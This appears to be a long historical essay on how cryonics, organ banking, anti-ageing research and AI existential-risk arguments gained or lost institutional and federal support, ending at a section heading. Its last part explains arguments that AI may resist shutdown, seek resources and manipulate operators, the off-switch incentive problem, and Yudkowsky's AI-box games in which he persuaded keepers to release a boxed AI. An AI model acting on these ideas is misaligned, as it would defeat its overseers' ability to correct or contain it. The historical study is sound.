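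The Society for Cryobiology began in 1964, the year Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*, and some of its members were friendly to cryonics at first. Five scientists were still on the cryonics societies' advisory council in March 1969. One of them, Armand Karow, took grant money from the Cryonics Society of New York for research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. In July 1968 the New York society had to freeze a man named Steven Mandel at short notice. Its secretary, Saul Kent, telephoned Arthur Rowe, later the editor of the journal *Cryobiology*, and by Kent's account Rowe gave him practical advice on chemicals and temperatures. Rowe later told the press that reviving a frozen person was like turning hamburger back into a cow.

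According to Darwin, by early 1970 colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the council to resign. Karow told him that he had lost a place on the journal's editorial board because of cryonics and had "learned his lesson". Darwin also accuses Harold Meryman, a Red Cross scientist who became the Society's president, of threatening a manufacturer with a boycott until it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. Darwin does not name his source, a manager at the firm. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist who belonged to the Society, made the same accusation in Alcor's *Cryonics* (1982), but he may have heard it from the same source.

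The Society for Cryobiology's leaders began drafting a policy on "cadaver freezing" in September 1981. The drafts soon leaked, and *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (Crowley, 2010) collects them from Alcor's website. In one, the board called the chance of reviving a frozen person "zero". In another, it wrote that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on the hope of revival bordered on fraud. In April 1982, Darwin wrote to Meryman, threatening legal action over any allegation of fraud. The final version omitted the word, called cadaver freezing "an act of faith, not science", and left each person free to choose what happened to their body.

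New bylaws came with the statement. Darwin and Leaf agree that too few members attended the business meeting in Houston in the summer of 1982 for a valid vote, and that Leaf's objections forced the board to hold a postal ballot. In Darwin's version, Meryman told the meeting that a quorum didn't matter among friends, but Leaf, who was there and reported it that November, wrote that Meryman declared a quorum and then said he had been joking. Leaf added that two governors later tried again to hold a vote.

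In the ballot, 46% of about 395 members voted. Of those, 93% approved the policy statement and 92% the bylaws, so about 167 people, or two-fifths of the membership, voted for the bylaws. Darwin accepts that the members, as well as Meryman, wanted cryonicists out.

Section 2.04 took effect on 15 September 1982 and was still in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995). It allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they considered harmful to the Society, including people who engaged in or promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". Darwin describes the clause as "denying membership" to cryonicists, which makes exclusion sound automatic, but the board could choose whether to use it. His history names nobody expelled under it. The bylaws also required members to support the Society's policies, as Leaf had warned in a letter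 to the membership, and the statement on cryonics was the first policy the board had made.

### What the cryobiologists had at stake

The cryobiologists had good scientific grounds for their judgement. In 1981 nobody had frozen a whole animal organ and confirmed that it worked afterwards, as the Society pointed out in its drafts. Cryonicists replied that future technology would repair the damage, but no experiment could test that. Leaf asked whether Meryman, whose laboratory was trying to freeze kidneys from dead donors, would call his own work an act of faith. But Meryman could thaw a kidney the next month and measure whether it worked, whereas a cryonicist had to wait for a technology that might never exist, and that difference matters to any agency paying for research.

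Cryonics had also just had its worst scandal. In 1979 investigators found nine abandoned, decomposed bodies in a vault in Chatsworth, California, where the Cryonics Society of California had promised to keep them frozen, according to Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*. Shoffstall is a sociologist from outside the movement, though Darwin gave him access to his archive. James Bedford, whom the same society had frozen in 1967, was not among the nine. Darwin's long account of why cryobiologists turned hostile leaves out Chatsworth. But the Society for Cryobiology started on its policy two years after the discovery, and anyone who knew about the families of the dead had reason to use the word "fraud".

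Other motives had less to do with whether the claims of cryonics were true. Mazur, then a governor of the Society, stated them most clearly in a 1986 letter to its lawyer, which Darwin reprints. He feared that an association with "body-freezers" would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive away younger members, and he objected to cryonicists charging their clients. He found well-known cryonicists whose research was scientifically adequate the hardest cases. Those who otherwise behaved like ordinary cryobiologists and kept their belief in cryonics private did "not cause us much concern". Mazur was sorting people by their public associations even when their research was sound, which is a clear example of what Gieryn calls boundary work.

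The board had applied that approach the year before. Leaf and his colleagues had presented work on cooling dogs whose blood they had replaced, which was unrelated to storing the dead. The Society's president and its treasurer, Gregory Fahy, defended the work, and the researchers agreed to leave out their cryonics affiliation. The board still voted ten to none, with one abstention, to tell the journal not to publish the abstracts, on the grounds that doing so would be "detrimental to the Society". Darwin quotes this from the minutes, and Mazur's letter confirms the refusal. In 1989 James Southard, the Society's vice-president, said on television that the Society would not exclude anyone who did genuine science, and that reviewers had found the dog research wanting. If Darwin's quotation is accurate, Southard was wrong about the reason.

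Some cryobiologists also thought cryonics would be bad for the world if it worked. In 1978 Charles Tandy, a cryonicist, proposed a National Institute of Low Temperature Biology whose goal would be human suspended animation. This was the closest the movement came to asking for a federal programme. In reply, Meryman called the idea "mischievous in the extreme" and said he feared that society could not control the result. Leaf reports that Meryman also expected a flood of money to produce undisciplined experiments.

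Few cryonicists seem to have shared Tandy's interest in federal money. Leaf boasted that he took no tax money for his animal research. In a poll of 66 readers that Alcor published alongside his report, 13 named Ayn Rand's libertarian novel *Atlas Shrugged* as one of the most important books in their lives, and only Ettinger's book was named more often. Cryobiologists could have blocked a grant application, but cryonicists rarely applied. Darwin says a supervisor warned one researcher in 1981 that he would never get federal money again if his interest in cryonics became known, though Darwin doesn't name the researcher.

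When governments did deal with cryonics, they treated it as a matter of handling corpses. In 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky urged California's funeral board to stop the practice. After Alcor froze the head of Dora Kent, Saul Kent's mother, in December 1987, the county coroner ruled her death a homicide because of drugs staff had given her, though prosecutors never charged anyone. California's health department refused to issue the permits Alcor needed to store bodies, so Alcor sued and won on appeal in 1992.

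The Society removed section 2.04, and with it the penalty, in December 2017. The statement it issued the following September no longer mentions cadavers or faith, but it still treats preserving a body, head or brain for revival as "an act of speculation or hope, not science", and so as outside the Society's concern. Cryonicists can point to the *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, which calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor".

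### How organ banking found its funders

Organ preservation had public money long before anyone campaigned for it. Meryman's laboratory received federal grants in the 1980s, and Britain's Medical Research Council supported a cryobiology unit under David Pegg, who had written one of the drafts against cryonics. But the council stopped funding Pegg's unit in 1991, which Darwin attributed to nearly 15 years without significant progress on organs.

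The idea that revived the field came from Meryman's own laboratory, where Fahy worked. In 1984, two years after the bylaw, Fahy, Meryman and two colleagues published the paper that proposed preserving organs by vitrification. Researchers still cite it, and *Preserved Kidneys Rewarmed and Transplanted in Rats*, a 2023 report on Lifespan.io, lists it as a reference. In 1985 Fahy and William Rall vitrified mouse embryos and revived them. Fertility clinics now store human eggs and embryos in much the same way.

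Fahy later became chief scientist of 21st Century Medicine, a small California company. Its main backer was the Life Extension Foundation, a vitamin and supplement seller co-founded by Saul Kent. The cryonicists the Society was keeping out thus paid for much of the research on vitrifying whole organs when few public agencies would. The company also sold its solutions for cryonics, and Alcor has used one called M22 since 2005. Wowk, one of the company's physicists, wrote openly in Alcor's magazine that cryonics means preserving a person for future therapy (*Matters of Life and Death*, 2022).

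In 2009 Fahy's team reported that it had vitrified a rabbit's kidney at about −130 °C, warmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit that then lived on it for 48 days. It was a single success with a damaged kidney, but it gave advocates an experiment to cite.

In the 2010s, the Organ Preservation Alliance began campaigning for organ banking as an answer to the transplant shortage. The charity started at Singularity University, the futurist school co-founded by Ray Kurzweil, and held a summit of scientists and officials in 2015. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ (Phelan, 2026, *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*). Surgeons have at most six hours to transplant a heart or lung and about 36 for a kidney. Storage could give doctors time to find a better match and save organs that hospitals now throw away.

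The Alliance and its allies asked for money to help living patients, and left out the cryonicists' claim about the dead. *Freezing and safely reheating donor kidneys for transplant*, a summary of one research project, lists people with end-stage kidney disease who are eligible for a transplant as the expected beneficiaries. A funding agency can count these patients, and doctors can measure whether they are better off. Surgeons had wanted to store organs since the 1960s, so organ banking was not just cryonics under a new name. The futurists contributed money for Fahy's company and a campaign that brought the separate researchers together.

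The Defense Department had its own use for the technology, because Army surgeons wanted to store skin, blood vessels and limbs for wounded soldiers. Around 2015 the department opened small-business grants for preserving organs and tissues. In 2017 Bischof's group used nanoparticles to warm pig arteries and heart valve tissue in volumes of up to 50 millilitres, with support from the Army's medical research command, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The following year DARPA started a programme called Biostasis, a word that cryonicists also use for their practice. DARPA's programme aimed to slow the chemistry in a wounded soldier's cells for long enough for the soldier to reach a hospital.

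Also in 2017, *Nature Biotechnology* published a review by Sebastian Giwa, the Alliance's founder, and about forty others that called for a large effort on preservation. His co-authors included Fahy and John Baust, a former president of the Society who, according to Darwin, had compared publishing the cryonicists' dog research in 1985 with publishing Josef Mengele's. In 2020 the National Science Foundation chose Bischof's proposal for an engineering research centre, ATP-Bio, which the University of Minnesota runs with Massachusetts General Hospital and other partners. This brought organ preservation to at least the programme level.

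### What the money has produced

Results have come quickly since then, though teams store kidneys in different ways and test them for different lengths of time.

| Reported | Organ | Storage | Result after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rat kidneys | Vitrified at −150 °C for up to 100 days | All five rats recovered full kidney function |
| 2025 | Pig kidney | Frozen for 10 days | Produced urine |
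| April 2026 | Pig kidney | Partially frozen at −15 °C and flown from Boston to France | Survived for a week |
| October 2026 | Pig kidneys | Vitrified at −150 °C for months, one for over a year | Regained colour and produced urine |

The rat transplants are still the best evidence that a vitrified organ can keep an animal alive. The Minnesota team warmed each kidney in 90 seconds, according to Freethink's *Cryogenically frozen organs successfully transplanted into rats for the first time*. The kidneys took 45 minutes to start making urine, compared with a few minutes for fresh ones, and worked poorly for two to three weeks. After a month, Finger could not tell them from fresh transplants.

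Phelan credits the 2025 pig transplant to the Minnesota team, but surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital performed it, using many techniques from Bischof's laboratory, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF-funded researchers successfully transplant cryopreserved pig kidney*. ATP-Bio's own *Frozen for 10 Days. Transplanted Successfully* called it "a first in medical science", but it was a first only for large animals, since rats had already received kidneys stored ten times as long. The ERC Association's *First Successful Transatlantic Organ Transplantation* similarly describes the April 2026 result as long-term survival, though the graft lasted a week. Partial freezing at −15 °C lets surgeons store an organ for days or weeks, not indefinitely.

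The October 2026 result is the most important for organ banking because a pig's kidney is about as big as a person's. Finger's team stored the kidneys in a glass-like state, warmed them with nanoparticles and tested them on machines before transplanting them into pigs. The researchers have yet to show that these kidneys can keep a pig alive for long, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Peter Kilbride, a cryobiologist outside the project, said that people had tried and failed for years to get this far. The team expects human organs to be harder to cool and harder to load with chemicals without poisoning them, so warming is no longer the only obstacle.

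None of this shows that cryonics works. The kidneys Finger used came from healthy animals and went through a procedure designed for one organ. Darwin predicted in 1991 that a successful method for preserving organs would make cryobiologists more aggressive and lead them to ask the government to keep the method from cryonics patients. Instead, the Society dropped its bylaw while the research was advancing.

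### Nectome and the preserved brain

Brain preservation brought the two sides back into conflict, this time over a federal grant. At 21st Century Medicine, Fahy and a younger colleague developed a method that starts by pumping the fixative glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels. The fixative links proteins together within minutes, which holds the brain's structure in place. The researchers can then add cryoprotectant slowly, without shrinking the tissue, and cool the brain to a glassy state. They published the method in 2015 in *Cryobiology*, the Society's journal, while the bylaw was still in force. In 2016 the method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for keeping the connections in a rabbit's brain intact.

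A brain preserved this way is chemically dead. Anyone hoping to return would depend on a future technology that could read the brain's structure and rebuild the mind from it, probably in a computer. Many cryonicists were unconvinced. *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation*, by writers close to Alcor, accepted chemical preservation as a possible alternative in theory but argued that practical considerations strongly favoured cryopreservation.

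Fahy's colleague co-founded Nectome in 2016 to develop the method. The company won about $960,000 from the National Institute of Mental Health, part of the National Institutes of Health, to preserve and image whole brains in very fine detail. Neuroscientists want to do this so they can map how brain cells connect. Some of the money went to Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, which had invented a way to swell tissue so that its finer details are visible under a microscope. The grant text mentioned a commercial opportunity in brain preservation, including for drug research.

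In March 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Nectome also hoped to preserve the brains of terminally ill people under California's assisted-dying law, starting the procedure while they were still alive. Its co-founder described the method as "100 percent fatal". Twenty-five people had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. Some neuroscientists were appalled, including Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, who said that the company rested on a false proposition and that people might kill themselves because of it.

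MIT announced on 2 April that it would end its part of the contract, citing the scientific premises behind Nectome's commercial plans and the company's public statements. It added that Boyden had no personal stake in the firm. It also said nobody knew whether any method could preserve all the molecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness. Nectome accepted the decision and said that using the method on people too soon would be irresponsible.

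Nectome's chemistry had been acceptable as a tool for mapping brains, but it became an embarrassment once the public learned that the company also wanted to sell it as a way to survive death. Mazur had drawn much the same line in 1986. MIT did not say that the chemistry had failed or that the research was unsound. But Nectome had also taken deposits for a service whose benefit nobody could demonstrate, and a university had reason to object to that even if it had no interest in policing what counts as science.

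By 2026 Nectome had returned to its original plan, except that it no longer planned to start preservation while the patient was alive. In a preprint that year, its researchers described preserving whole pig brains with a procedure designed for people who choose a physician-assisted death. They found that they had to start within minutes of the heart stopping, so the method suits only scheduled deaths. The company says it will offer preservation to terminally ill people who donate their brains and bodies for research. It still depends on the few state laws that let patients choose when to die.

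## How did the campaign against ageing reach US health agencies?

Nectome and the cryonics companies offered to preserve people who were already dying, whereas Aubrey de Grey wanted to prevent the physical decline that comes with ageing. De Grey was a computer scientist who maintained a fruit-fly database for Cambridge's genetics department. In 2002 he and several colleagues proposed Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a plan to undo the damage that builds up in the body with age.

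Senescence here means the rise in a person's risk of illness and death with age. In a rich country, a 30-year-old has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying within a year. The risk doubles about every eight years, so at 86 it is near 13%. If it stayed at 0.1%, people would live about a thousand years on average. De Grey told the BBC in 2004 that the first person to reach 1,000 might already be 60. He reasoned that early treatments only had to keep people alive until better ones arrived. If they gave a 60-year-old another 25 years, researchers would have that long to find better treatments.

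He sorted the damage into seven kinds and proposed a repair for each:

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells that die and are not replaced | Stem cells |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours divide without limit, then restock the body's stem cells about once a decade |
| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power plants | Put spare copies of their genes in the nucleus |
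| Worn-out cells that refuse to die | Kill them |
| Stiffening links between proteins outside cells | Drugs that cut the links |
| Waste outside cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from soil bacteria that can digest it |

De Grey thought doctors could do all this without first understanding how ageing works, much as a mechanic can keep an old car going by replacing parts. *Undoing Aging with Molecular and Cellular Damage Repair*, published in MIT Technology Review, sets out his side's case and lists three older approaches as failures, including imitating the way famine lengthens the lives of short-lived animals.

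### Twenty-eight gerontologists and a prize

In November 2005, 28 researchers on ageing rejected SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They wrote that none of the proposed therapies had ever extended the life of any organism, and that the idea of making old people young within our lifetimes "commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. The first author, Huber Warner, had run the biology of ageing programme at the National Institute on Aging (NIA), the main federal funder of the field. De Grey replied in the same journal that gerontologists were not the right people to judge his therapies, because most of them came from outside gerontology.

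Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine Technology Review, had run a hostile column about de Grey but by June 2005 had failed to find a working gerontologist to debunk SENS, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. In July he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist with publications on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation each put up half the money. The judges included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Craig Venter, whose company had sequenced the human genome.

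The judges announced in July 2006 that nobody had met the standard. Venter wrote that the best entry, by the biologist Preston Estep and colleagues, had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's proponents "have not made a compelling case for it". Pontin gave Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 anyway. He told Live Science it was his gift for "a fair and sincere effort", but the Methuselah Foundation called the payment a "smokescreen". *On the SENS Challenge Result* (2006), a post on the pro-SENS blog Fight Aging!, described Pontin as trying to declare victory whatever the judges had found.

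Estep's team was unhappy too. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), they complained that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise, whereas de Grey objected to having gerontologists as judges. The team also refused to treat SENS as "legitimate science or engineering". The contest could not have helped SENS much in any case, because its terms put the whole burden of proof on the critics, and an idea can easily be worth debating before it has been tested.

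The *EMBO Reports* verdict mattered more for public money, because its signatories included people who advised the NIA and ran its experiments. It also rested on a fair test, which was whether any of the repairs had worked in an animal. One did in 2011, when a team at the Mayo Clinic genetically engineered mice so that a drug would kill their worn-out cells, which delayed some age-related disorders. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $125 million effort to map such cells in the body. That year the review *Cellular Senescence* noted that many people dismissed SENS as science fiction, but it called treatments aimed at these cells one of the most promising routes to longer life. De Grey deserves some credit for putting these cells on his list, though scientists had suspected since the 1960s that they contributed to ageing.

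### Geroscience

In 2006 three of the 28 signatories, Jay Olshansky, Richard Miller and Robert Butler, joined the policy scholar Daniel Perry in asking Congress for $3 billion a year to slow ageing by about seven years. The risk of death doubles in roughly that time, so a seven-year delay would halve it at every age. It should also delay cancer, heart disease and dementia together, whereas curing one of them leaves the patient exposed to the others. Their plan would only postpone the rise in risk with age, which de Grey wanted to stop.

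In 2003 President Bush's bioethics council published a report, *Beyond Therapy*, that described the impulse behind research on slowing ageing as "the equivalent of a desire for immortality". Two scientists on the council, Elizabeth Blackburn and Janet Rowley, protested in *Reason as Our Guide* (2004) that all reliable evidence was against immortality and that the council had declined to make the changes they asked for. Researchers who wanted federal grants therefore already had to deny a goal that de Grey was advertising.

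The new approach soon became known as geroscience, a term from the Buck Institute in California, where another signatory, Gordon Lithgow, worked. Geroscience means treating ageing itself to delay several diseases at once. Felipe Sierra, who headed the NIA's division of ageing biology, brought staff from many of the NIH's disease institutes into a geroscience interest group, which held a summit in Bethesda in 2013. Sierra could argue for this approach to a cancer or heart institute without asking its staff to accept any claims about living to 1,000.

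Geroscience had also produced results. Since the early 2000s the NIA had paid three laboratories to give the same drugs to genetically varied mice, so that each finding could be checked across all three. Miller and David Harrison, also a signatory, each ran one of the laboratories. In 2009 they reported that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, made mice live longer even when treatment began at 600 days of age, late middle age for a mouse. The age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

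The mainstream list of what goes wrong with age has come to look much like de Grey's. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares SENS with the "hallmarks of aging", a widely used classification from 2013 that, like SENS, includes worn-out cells, faulty mitochondria and exhausted stem cells. The hallmarks classify processes for researchers to study, while SENS is a set of repairs.

Geroscience had evidence and a respectable name but still did not get a large human trial. Around 2015, Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and colleagues proposed giving people metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to test whether it delayed the onset of dementia, cancer and heart disease. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, reports that the trial never started because nobody paid for it. The NIA had a scientific reason to hesitate, since metformin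 alone had not significantly lengthened life in its mouse tests. Drug companies had little reason to pay for a trial of a medicine that anyone could make.

### PROSPR and the blood pressure of ageing

In 2022 President Biden created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), modelled on DARPA. One of its programme managers, Andrew Brack, a biologist who had studied how muscle loses its ability to repair itself with age, started a programme called Proactive Solutions for Prolonging Resilience (PROSPR). In February 2026 the agency awarded contracts worth up to $144 million over five years to seven teams, four from universities and three from companies. ARPA-H says each team's payments depend on meeting research milestones. Cambrian BioPharma could receive $30.8 million for a relative of rapamycin, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H designates up to $144M for anti-aging medical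 research*. That may be the largest sum a company has announced for one team.

The money is meant to solve the problem that stopped Barzilai. Showing that a drug lengthens life could take 20 years, and regulators approve drugs for diseases, but ageing is not a disease. Brack wants a measurement that changes within one to three years of treatment and predicts what will happen over the next 20. One member of the Stanford-led team calls it "the blood pressure of aging". That team is looking for such a score in existing health records and wrist-monitor data. A Columbia-led group that includes Barzilai is searching stored samples from past trials of metformin, rapamycin and two other drugs. A team in San Antonio plans a late-stage trial of three approved drugs in healthy people in their sixties.

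A score of this kind can predict illness well and still mislead, because a drug may improve the score without improving health. In 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol as intended, after more patients died on it than without it. PROSPR's teams will have to show that improving the score also improves people's health, and five years is a short time to do that.

Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who is not involved in PROSPR, told Leslie that it was the first serious effort to move successes in animals to people. He thought ARPA-H was right to aim at health, with longer life as "a fine side effect". Austad had signed the 2005 rejection of SENS, but his approval of PROSPR is consistent with that because PROSPR owes little to de Grey. The three drugs in the San Antonio trial each reproduce some effect of eating less: rapamycin blocks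 a signal to cells that food is plentiful, the second drug makes the kidneys discard sugar, and semaglutide cuts appetite. This is close to the famine approach that de Grey's side had called a failure. The approach got this far because of the mouse results, but the trial also needed an agency whose managers could fund it without first tying it to a particular disease.

### A programme manager who wants to replace the brain

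ARPA-H's other venture came from much closer to the fringe. In August 2024 it hired Jean Hébert, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Albert Einstein College of Medicine, whose book *Replacing Aging* (2020) argues that people can live indefinitely only by replacing every part of the body with a young one. He thinks pills will never be enough because even the protein scaffolding between cells decays. According to MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little*, he had become a star among "immortalists" and was a mentor for the Longevity Biotech Fellowship, a group that proposes moving old people's heads onto cloned bodies grown without a working brain. The group's co-founder praised replacement because "it doesn't require you to understand aging", an argument de Grey had also made.

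The brain is the difficult part, because replacing it all at once would destroy the person. Hébert wants to add small pieces of young tissue to the neocortex, the outer layer that handles the senses, reasoning and memory, slowly enough for the old tissue to pass on its functions. He relies on the case of a man whose brain adjusted to a benign tumour the size of an orange, with no apparent change in his speech or behaviour, and on evidence that young nerve cells transplanted into people with epilepsy seem to join the existing circuits. Rusty Gage of the Salk Institute, a pioneer of such transplants, replied that researchers had tried for years to graft larger pieces of fetal brain into adult animals, with inconclusive results. "If it worked, we'd all be doing more of it," he said.

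Hébert said that he had proposed a $110 million project to ARPA-H and that the government "didn't blink". The programme that followed, Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT), had a different purpose. The health department's announcement of 10 July 2025, *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence*, presented it as help for victims of stroke and injury. Hébert now speaks of wounded soldiers. In his laboratory he had studied the brains of aborted fetuses as a guide to building tissue, but FRONT uses only stem cells made from adult cells, according to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*.

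ARPA-H told applicants to expect several awards and said it would not disclose their size, according to a notice circulated by the Technion, an Israeli university. It chose one team, led by a company named Sophrosyne Biosciences, for three phases over five years. The first target is a small stroke in the part of the brain that controls movement, according to ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy*. A second call for work on brain repair, BRAINS, also rules out human embryos and fetal tissue and takes full proposals until February 2027, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair*.

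FRONT is still built around Hébert's scientific question. A graft that restores movement after a stroke would answer Gage and would also be the first step towards replacing an ageing brain, so a sceptic can support the experiment without sharing the hope behind it. But the laboratory evidence was thinner than it was for rapamycin, and the agency's choice of manager mattered more. Few officials with a budget supported Drexler's proposal for molecular factories, whereas Hébert got to write the call for proposals himself.

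### Jim O'Neill

The most senior appointment came in June 2025, when Jim O'Neill became deputy secretary of health and human services, second in command of the department that contains the NIH, ARPA-H and the Food and Drug Administration. He had been chief executive of the SENS Research Foundation, the charity set up to pursue de Grey's programme, and the Foresight Institute lists him among its people (*Jim O'Neill*). He had also worked in the department from 2002 to 2008, rising to principal associate deputy secretary.

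Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged senators to reject Jim O'Neill. It wrote that he appeared to share the investor Peter Thiel's "obsession with anti-aging", but it objected mainly to his wish to deregulate health care. The Senate confirmed him, and that August he also became acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Perrone (2025) reported in *The new head of the CDC has no training in medicine* that O'Neill had once helped Thiel with plans for man-made islands outside American territory.

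There is better evidence for the influence of Brack and Hébert, who could choose what to fund, on the ageing programmes than for O'Neill's. ARPA-H hired Hébert ten months before O'Neill took office, under a president of the other party. FRONT launched a month after O'Neill was sworn in, too soon for him to have designed it, though the announcement included a statement from him. ARPA-H announced the PROSPR awards in the month he left. As a sympathetic deputy secretary, O'Neill may have protected both programmes from budget cuts, and internal documents might one day show it.

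O'Neill lost both jobs in a shake-up in February 2026, and President Trump chose him to run the National Science Foundation, according to Bravender's *Trump taps ex-RFK Jr. aide to lead National Science Foundation* (2026). The Senate health committee scheduled a vote on his nomination for 18 November without having held a hearing. Two Democrats objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026). The health committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, took the vote off the agenda on the morning it was due. The committee never voted on O'Neill, although Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) quotes a report that it "rejected" him. He remained a nominee with no federal post, and Democrats take over the Senate in January.

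Cassidy objected that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science" against the decisions of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to Raw Story's *Trump nominee's vote scrapped by GOP leader* (2026). His objection did not concern longevity. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the nomination because it wanted a scientist in charge of the agency.

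## How did the argument that AI could end humanity get into universities?

People who feared that advanced AI could end humanity had only an argument, unlike the scientists who won federal money for slowing ageing, who had results in mice. Around 2000, most of those who took the argument seriously belonged to a few mailing lists. By 2015, philosophers at Oxford and Cambridge and some leading computer scientists were working on versions of it.

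### The argument in four steps

Machines may come to exceed human ability, possibly within a short time. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

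The machine's goals need not match ours. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who did most to bring the argument into universities, later called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, if intelligence means skill at predicting and planning. His best-known example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory for them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) explains why telling it to stop at a million doesn't help much. The machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting with all the equipment it can get.

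The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goals also give a machine reason to gain resources and resist correction, because extra resources help with almost anything and a machine can't reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal. Designing an off switch that a machine has no reason to manipulate is hard. Suppose a machine expects 10 points from a safe plan. If it gets nothing for being shut down, it gains by disabling the switch. If it gets 20, it gains by frightening its operators into pressing the switch. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both motives, but the machine could then take a gamble that earns 30 points one time in three and nothing otherwise, and get itself shut down for 10 points whenever it loses. That averages almost 17 points, so it prefers the gamble to the safe plan.

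If a machine is more capable than its makers and has reason to stop them from changing it, they may never be able to correct their mistakes.

Critics can dispute the argument at several points. The orthogonality thesis shows only that a dangerous goal is possible, not that engineers are likely to produce one. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a machine that pursues its goal as far as it can, and Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures we know, don't obviously behave like that. The mistake is most likely to be permanent if a single system gets far ahead of all the others. According to Ough (2025) in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought AI was developing into many systems instead, though he allowed that this could change.

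### Ideas older than the futurists

The Extropians and the Singularity Institute did not invent these steps. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, collected earlier versions in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), including these:

| Idea | Early version |
|---|---|
| Machines could replace people as the dominant beings | The writer Samuel Butler, in 1863, who wanted people to destroy every machine |
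| They could take control soon after learning to think | Turing, in 1951 |
| A machine could do harm by following its instructions | Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots built to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist |
| Cutting off the power might not work | Good, in 1970, who suggested that the machine could choose its own operators and later replace them with robots |
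| A machine might hide its plans while gathering resources | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death |

Good wanted someone to start an association to consider the question, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, lists no such association. One reader complained that the timeline left out the sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, the reader replied that nobody bothers to refute an idea until it becomes popular, which is probably right. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. That is fair for the research field, but most of the ideas were already in print when the two men started.

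### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians' e-mail list opened in 1991. Muehlhauser says it hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Outsiders can't check much of this because subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private.

At the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the intelligence explosion. He expected the first AI able to improve itself to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so he thought its goals would determine the outcome. He proposed a "Friendly AI" whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would revise its idea of friendliness from experience. He later suggested that this AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where those wishes agreed. Burden and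 colleagues note that he left open how much agreement was enough.

In 2001 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. One subject was whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer and only talk to it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had argued in 1993 that a much faster mind would give its keepers helpful advice that would also set it free. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in typed conversations, and two people who had been sure they could keep it locked up let him out. He lost two of three later games and never published the transcripts, so we know only that he could sometimes persuade people to let him out.

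The institute relied on donations, and in 2002 it asked potential donors whether a small gift would do more good elsewhere, according to Gleiberman's critical working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023). Burden and colleagues couldn't establish when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI, though Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. In 2012 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It passed its conference, the Singularity Summit, and its old brand to Kurzweil's Singularity University, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).

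Yudkowsky kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the Extropians' confidence that faster progress was always better. He added the research question of how to specify the goals of a machine that nobody could correct afterwards. But he had left high school to teach himself and worked outside universities, and few academics read him.

### Bostrom's existential risk
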